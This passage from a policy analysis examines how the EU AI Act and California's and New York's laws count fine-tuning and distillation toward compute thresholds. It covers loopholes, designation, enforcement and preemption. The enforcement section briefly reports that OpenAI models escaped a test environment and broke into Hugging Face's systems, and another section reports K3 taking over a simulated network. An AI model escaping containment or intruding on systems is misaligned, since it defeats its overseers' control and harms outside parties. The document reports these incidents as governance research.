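Composer 2 probably passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP as well. When a developer builds on existing weights, the Commission adds the compute used to train those weights to the developer's own, which brings Composer 2 to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Composer 2.5 to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The estimate for the Kimi base is rough, but it would have to be more than double the true figure for Composer 2 to fall below the threshold. Cursor could still argue that Composer is a specialised programming tool, not a general-purpose model, or that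 it doesn't match the most advanced models.

### How much a small modification can change

The European Commission defends the high limit as a way to let most developers build on existing models without heavy regulation. A lower limit could have required someone who spent $426 on fine-tuning to write a copyright policy and publish a data summary. When a modifier stays below the limit, the original provider keeps its duties, and a company that builds a product on the modified model still has to follow the Act's rules for AI systems.

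The main objection is that compute is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. DeepSeek fine-tuned its 32-billion-parameter student model on at most 13 billion tokens, counting repeated passes. For a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third limit would be nearly 400 times as high. Yet the student model scored 46 points higher on the AIME mathematics test than Alibaba's own version of the same base model. Most people would call that a significant change in capability, and the Commission's principle is that someone who makes such a change becomes a provider. Small modifications can also weaken a model's safeguards.

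The relative limit allows very large amounts of compute for modifying the largest models. A third of K3's estimated pretraining compute is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the estimate for pretraining Kimi K2.5 from scratch. A company could use that much compute to modify K3 without becoming a provider.

Leaving responsibility with the original provider works best when the provider controls the weights, as when customers fine-tune a model through its own service. Moonshot cannot see what everyone who downloads K3 does with it, nor can it recall the copies. The Commission's reasoning implies that providers can foresee the effects of smaller modifications. But in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), another study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues wrote that they knew of no technique for predicting how far a given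 amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and were sceptical that one would appear soon.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour instead. An evaluator could compare the original and modified models' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers question by question. Compute, the amount of data and the type of fine-tuning could serve as substitutes that are easier to measure, once experiments had shown how well they predict behaviour. The researchers set no numerical limit, because they consider that a legal and political decision.

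A behavioural test would probably identify DeepSeek's student models as new models. But it would also require every modifier to test its model to find out whether the law applied, and a small company can calculate its compute much more easily than it can run such a test. One compromise would be to keep the one-third rule for most modifiers and require behavioural tests only when someone modifies a model with systemic risk. There are few such models, and a mistake about one of them could do more harm.

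The Commission has left itself room to change the one-third threshold, which it calls "indicative", and gives no calculation to justify it. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold today, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on post-training.

### Designation by capability

The Act also lets the Commission give systemic-risk status to a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

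In principle, designation could cover a model that became very capable through cheap post-training, but the standard is high. DeepSeek's distilled models would not have met it, since they were weaker than R1, their teacher model.

It is unclear whether the Commission has used this power, which it has had since August 2025. The scientists could not have sent an alert before June 2026, when the Commission appointed them. An internal note from early 2026 also listed further work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside that year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

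The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (25 November 2026) describes the first enforcement actions but mentions no designation. Any designation should eventually become public, because the Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### Whether 10²⁵ is out of date

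The 10²⁵ threshold dates from 2023, and European governments have pressed the Commission to revise it. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without lawmakers having to reopen the whole law.

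A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change. He expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months. Erben and colleagues had recommended using the threshold to pick out the 10–20 most advanced models, which it would no longer do if the list were several times that long.

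Whether the number should go up or down depends on what it is for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites two trends, both measured up to about 2024. The compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, while better algorithms had the same effect as doubling the compute every nine months. If both trends continued from late 2023 to late 2026, the first would be a reason to raise the number and the second a reason to lower it.

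| Aim of the threshold | Calculation | Equivalent of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover models at the same distance from the leaders | 10²⁵ × 4³ to 10²⁵ × 5³ | 6 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Cover models with the same capability | 10²⁵ ÷ 2⁴ | 6 × 10²³ |

The Act's wording favours the first aim, since it defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models. The Commission has also written that it has no fixed level of capability in mind. But a model that can help someone attack a computer network remains just as dangerous when another company releases a better one.

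A large increase in the threshold would remove K3 from the systemic-risk class unless the Commission designated it, even though K3 took over a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. K3's estimated 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the present threshold but would be far below the new one. Lowering the threshold to 6 × 10²³ FLOP would create the opposite problem by covering even the 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the DPO example. A higher threshold combined with regular use of designation would avoid both problems, but the Commission would have to test many more models itself.

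### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, run its own tests on models, and require providers to make changes or withdraw a model from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with turnover below €500 million is €15 million. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

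The first test of these powers concerned accidents at frontier labs, not modified models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The legal position was unclear because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model broke out of its restrictions, whether the incident affected the EU, and what they changed afterwards.

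Access to documents may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that companies also judge what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and that the law does not require them to disclose these judgements as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices so that the AI Office can compare them.

The office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, and its AI safety unit had about 40, according to the newsletter's October issue. A staff this size could not check every fine-tuned model on the market, so the Commission depends on modifiers to count their own compute and identify themselves. The small staff is also a practical argument for a high compute threshold for modifications.

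## How California and New York count fine-tuning and distillation

California and New York both set a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together with the original training. The European Commission instead compares a modifier's training compute with the original developer's. Neither state's law specifies whether a company that fine-tunes an open model must count the compute already used to train it. New York also had a clause for distilled models, but removed it three months after the governor signed it into law.

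### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would cost about $330 million at the A100 rate used for the earlier cases. Most of the duties it imposes concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

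| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, make no false statements about catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers |
| Large frontier developer (over $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates) | All of the above, and publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments, and report to the state on risks from models it uses internally |

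Only large developers face the law's fines, which go up to $1 million per violation.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), outside analysts estimated in October 2025 that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold. The open models in the earlier cases appear to fall below it. Even Composer 2.5 reaches about two-fifths of it, counting Kimi K2.5's training. Cheap post-training adds almost nothing to these totals. The DPO run in the earlier calculation used about one five-millionth of the threshold.

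### Whether a fine-tuner inherits the compute

Suppose a laboratory releases an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and another company fine-tunes it with 10²² FLOP for about $33,000. The fine-tuned model is a frontier model, because the law adds the two amounts. It is less clear whether the second company is a frontier developer.

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article on the legal website Lawfare, Curl (2025) says the statute seems to count the base model's compute. He warns that a company such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models, could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning one for customer service. But the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold. The company in Curl's example used less than a ten-thousandth of the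 total compute itself. The wording therefore favours the view that the base model's compute doesn't count towards the company's total, although a court could decide that building on a model counts as using the compute behind it.

Whether a fine-tuner inherits the original model's compute matters less for a small company than for a large one. If it does, a company with revenue below $500 million would have to publish a short report and disclose serious incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. A company of Airbnb's size would need a full risk plan and could be fined. If fine-tuners don't inherit compute, companies such as Cursor could offer products close to the frontier with little oversight, as Curl points out.

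Counting the original model's training compute toward a modified version would also be hard to enforce. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither its customers nor the state can be sure whether a modified version exceeds the threshold. Unlike the EU's guidelines, California's law has no fallback figure for modifiers to use when the original compute is unknown.

Curl suggests counting all the compute behind a model but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. That would cover Google and exempt Airbnb, though someone would have to decide what counts as substantial. Under the statute, California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the definition, though Curl writes that the department can update it. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

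### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), recognised two kinds of frontier model:

- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model distilled from one of those at a compute cost above $5 million.

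The act defined distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Its duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, explained the clause in *The RAISE Act*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about an earlier draft. He said that without the clause, the law would not cover cases like DeepSeek's. But he also said the clause would not cover DeepSeek-V3, because he believed its teacher, OpenAI's o1, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

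A hypothetical example shows which models the clause would have caught. Company A trains a large model, then trains a smaller one on its outputs. Company B, which has never trained a frontier model, distils A's large model twice, once at great expense and once for about the cost of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model. Costs are at the A100 rate.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Cost | Frontier model in December 2025? | Did the duties apply to its developer? | Frontier model after the amendments? |
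|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's large model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | $400 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A's small model | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| B's expensive student | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | Yes | No | No |
| B's cheap student | 2.5 × 10²¹ | $8,300 | No | No | No |

The clause would therefore have changed the outcome only for A's small model. B would have needed 13 students at $8 million each before the act applied to it. Despite the reference to DeepSeek, the clause mainly covered large companies' own smaller models. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of models made this way.

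The clause might have covered few even of those. In June 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* reported an estimate by OpenAI's o3-pro that probably no existing distilled model had cost more than $5 million, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku. A language model's guess is weak evidence, but companies rarely publish such costs.

### Why New York dropped it

A New York governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature later amends it. Hochul used this power to propose replacing the AI bill's entire text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Legislators won some changes, according to City & State (2025), and she signed the bill on 19 December.

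Hochul objected in her approval message that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). She also wanted a "unified benchmark" with California (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The industry group Tech:NYC welcomed the change because it would reduce the patchwork of state rules (*Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*, 2025). None of these reasons is about distillation. The distillation clause seems to have disappeared because California's law had no equivalent, and no one has published an argument that it was unworkable.

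Critics quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said the rewrite weakened a bill meant to go further than SB 53. Copying California's rules also adds little, since the same large developers already have to follow them.

Hochul signed the amendments, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on 27 March 2026. They adopt California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, along with its $500 million revenue test, so New York now has the same uncertainty about inherited compute. New York's law still differs in requiring developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and in allowing penalties of $3 million for repeat violations. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether it covers them.

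### Four ways around a compute threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that could keep a capable model below a threshold. The paper predates both states' laws, but three of the four gaps it describes are still open in both.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | A measurable gain from about 14.4% more compute | Count fine-tuning when it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
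| Distillation and similar reuse of a trained model | Saves up to about 90% of training compute | Adjust the student's compute by up to ten times |
| Expansion (enlarging a trained model and training it further) | Saves 20–76% of training compute | Adjust for the saving |
| More computing for each answer | 100–1,000 times as much per answer can replace about 99% of training compute | Take computing at the time of use into account |

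They derived the 15% figure from a scaling law, which relates training compute to a model's error in predicting text. Repeated training runs differ by about 1% in this error, so they looked for an improvement of 2%, large enough to rule out chance. If error falls with compute to the power 0.15, the compute must grow by a factor of

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Under their rule, a model pretrained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cross the threshold if it were fine-tuned with another 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP (17% of the pretraining compute). It would not cross the threshold if it were fine-tuned with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (13%), even though the total would be above 10²⁶. California and New York count all fine-tuning, so the model would cross their threshold in both cases.

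The calculation assumes that fine-tuning improves a model about as much as extra pretraining with the same amount of compute. DeepSeek's distilled models are counterexamples, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge such exceptions. Their limit exempts the many small projects that officials could not realistically monitor, but it is no better than the EU's one-third rule at identifying large gains made with little compute.

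Adjusting for distillation is harder, because the result depends on how much compute it is assumed to have saved. Multiplying K3's estimated 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by ten gives 1.9 × 10²⁶, well over the threshold. Multiplying by three or five, which fits Epoch AI's guess of a few-fold saving, keeps K3 below it. A tenfold adjustment would also put Thinking Machines' Inkling over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, even though the company says that data from Kimi K2.5 and other open models played only a small part in its training. A fair adjustment would reflect how much each student model learned from its teacher, which nobody can yet measure reliably.

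The computing a model does when it is in use poses a different problem, because a developer cannot know during training how long its customers will let the model work on each answer. If the model is open-weight, the developer may never find out.

### Counting the teacher's compute

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting all the money and compute a developer uses to produce a model, including what it uses to train a teacher. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of R1, which DeepSeek used to help train V3. Under this rule, the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train the teacher would count toward A's small model, which would make it a frontier model again.

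They would exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets for free. Records for these are often incomplete, and anyone can already use them, so counting them would do little to identify new risks. A developer's own recent releases would still count. Otherwise, a company could publish a half-finished model and then build on it without counting it.

The rule works less well when someone else owns the teacher model. It seems to count the compute used to generate answers a company buys from a closed model, but not the compute used to train that model. If Moonshot collected 85 billion tokens from a version of Claude with 100 billion active parameters (a hypothetical size), generating them took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, less than 0.02% of the threshold. With an open teacher such as Kimi K2.5, the count would be zero.

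Always adding the teacher's full training compute would overcorrect. The s1 team, whose training run cost about $14, would have had to count all the compute Google used to train Gemini. A reader of Zvi's post raised a similar case, in which an intern spends a few hundred dollars distilling a very large Llama model. The RAISE Act's $5 million minimum avoided this problem. The American think tank CNAS (2026) notes that many companies legitimately distil their own models, and that OpenAI offers its business customers distillation tools.

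### How anyone would know the teacher

The owner of a closed teacher model can look for suspicious use of its service. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported distillation campaigns by Chinese companies. But account logs only record what someone asked for, not which answers were used to train a model. When the teacher's weights are public, a developer can run it privately and leave no log.

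Casper and colleagues would therefore require developers to submit itemised reports that officials could audit. The reports would need precise rules, because a disclosure that mentions only synthetic data, like Thinking Machines', does not identify the teacher model. An auditor could ask for the datasets and the records of how the company made them, but would struggle to check a company in another country.

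Even an honest developer may not know how much another model contributed to its own. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a common case in which a developer uses GPT to write examples for a small model that converts documents to clean text, and that small model then produces a large amount of training data for other models. GPT contributed to all of them, but no one could say how much of its ability reached the final model. A model's behaviour can also point to a source without showing how much that source mattered. For example, some of the Olmo team's models introduced themselves as ChatGPT.

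Counting the teacher model is therefore most practical when one company owns both models and has records of both training runs. New York's clause would mostly have applied in those cases. Removing the clause took some small models out of the law, but their developers are still subject to the law because of their larger models. The law never covered outside companies with cheap student models.

### Regulating the company

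A law can regulate the company that makes a model instead of tracing which earlier models it was derived from. A company's accounts are easier to audit than its training data, and rules for the company can cover all its models, including fine-tuned and distilled ones. Casper and colleagues mention this as an option when a developer has many similar models. California and New York partly take this approach by using a revenue test, but a company must also have a model above 10²⁶ FLOP to be covered.

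A Michigan bill, HB 4668, uses spending instead of a compute threshold. It would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The rough estimates for Composer 2 and 2.5 add up to about $170 million, so the bill could cover Cursor even though its models appear to fall below California's threshold. Airbnb would probably be exempt unless it spent far more on AI than a customer-service project needs.

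The main objection is that a small company can make a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged this in SB 53, writing that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation. Cheap post-training makes such risks more likely.

### Testing for capability

If a law is meant to address what a model can do, the most direct approach is to test the model. The law would then cover a distilled model that could help someone attack a power grid, regardless of what it cost or which model it was distilled from. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came close to this approach. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it covered models that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024.

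As with the behavioural tests proposed for the EU, developers would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied. Tests can miss abilities, and developers who wanted to avoid regulation would have little reason to test thoroughly. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bores for The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that evaluators who build tools around a model rarely know whether better tools would have revealed more abilities.

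With a general test, regulators could treat K3 as a frontier model even though it was far behind the leading American models at hacking, or overlook a model that excelled only at hacking. Separate tests for the most serious dangers would be better, but regulators would have to keep them secret and up to date so that developers couldn't train for them.

### Preparing for abilities that spread

However governments define a frontier model, they cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. For dangers that will spread anyway, they can use the months before open models catch up to strengthen defences, for example by repairing vulnerable software, monitoring for new diseases and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work against any model, wherever it was made and whether or not its developer obeys the law.

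Bores took a similar view of hacking. He told The Cognitive Revolution that his bill did not require developers to consider cyber risk, largely because the capability already existed and "maybe that ship has sailed". SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do cover some cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

The main objection is that defences may be slow or inadequate against the worst harms. A software company can fix a flaw in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer. Labenz used Covid-19 to show how much small risks can matter. If a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic with 10 million deaths, the expected number of deaths would be 100, which was the threshold for critical harm in the original RAISE Act. Preventing or delaying access to such a model may be very valuable, even if it works only temporarily.

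Stronger defences also depend on early warning. The leading models usually show a dangerous ability months before cheap ones do, so defenders could learn what to prepare for from the incident reports and risk assessments that the state laws require. This is a reason to keep rules for the largest developers even if those rules cannot cover every student model. The reports will be more useful if developers give more detail and officials share it quickly.

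### Federal preemption

The federal government may override both state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) predicts that the government will argue that such laws interfere with interstate commerce or force companies to make statements against their will. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the outcome depends on the courts and Congress.

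In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to preempt state AI laws. The law firm Cooley then advised companies that California's and New York's laws would stand until Congress or a court acted. Both states let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following equivalent federal rules, if the state approves those rules. To replace the states' other requirements, Congress would also have to define which models a federal law covers and decide, as the states did, how to treat fine-tuned and distilled models.
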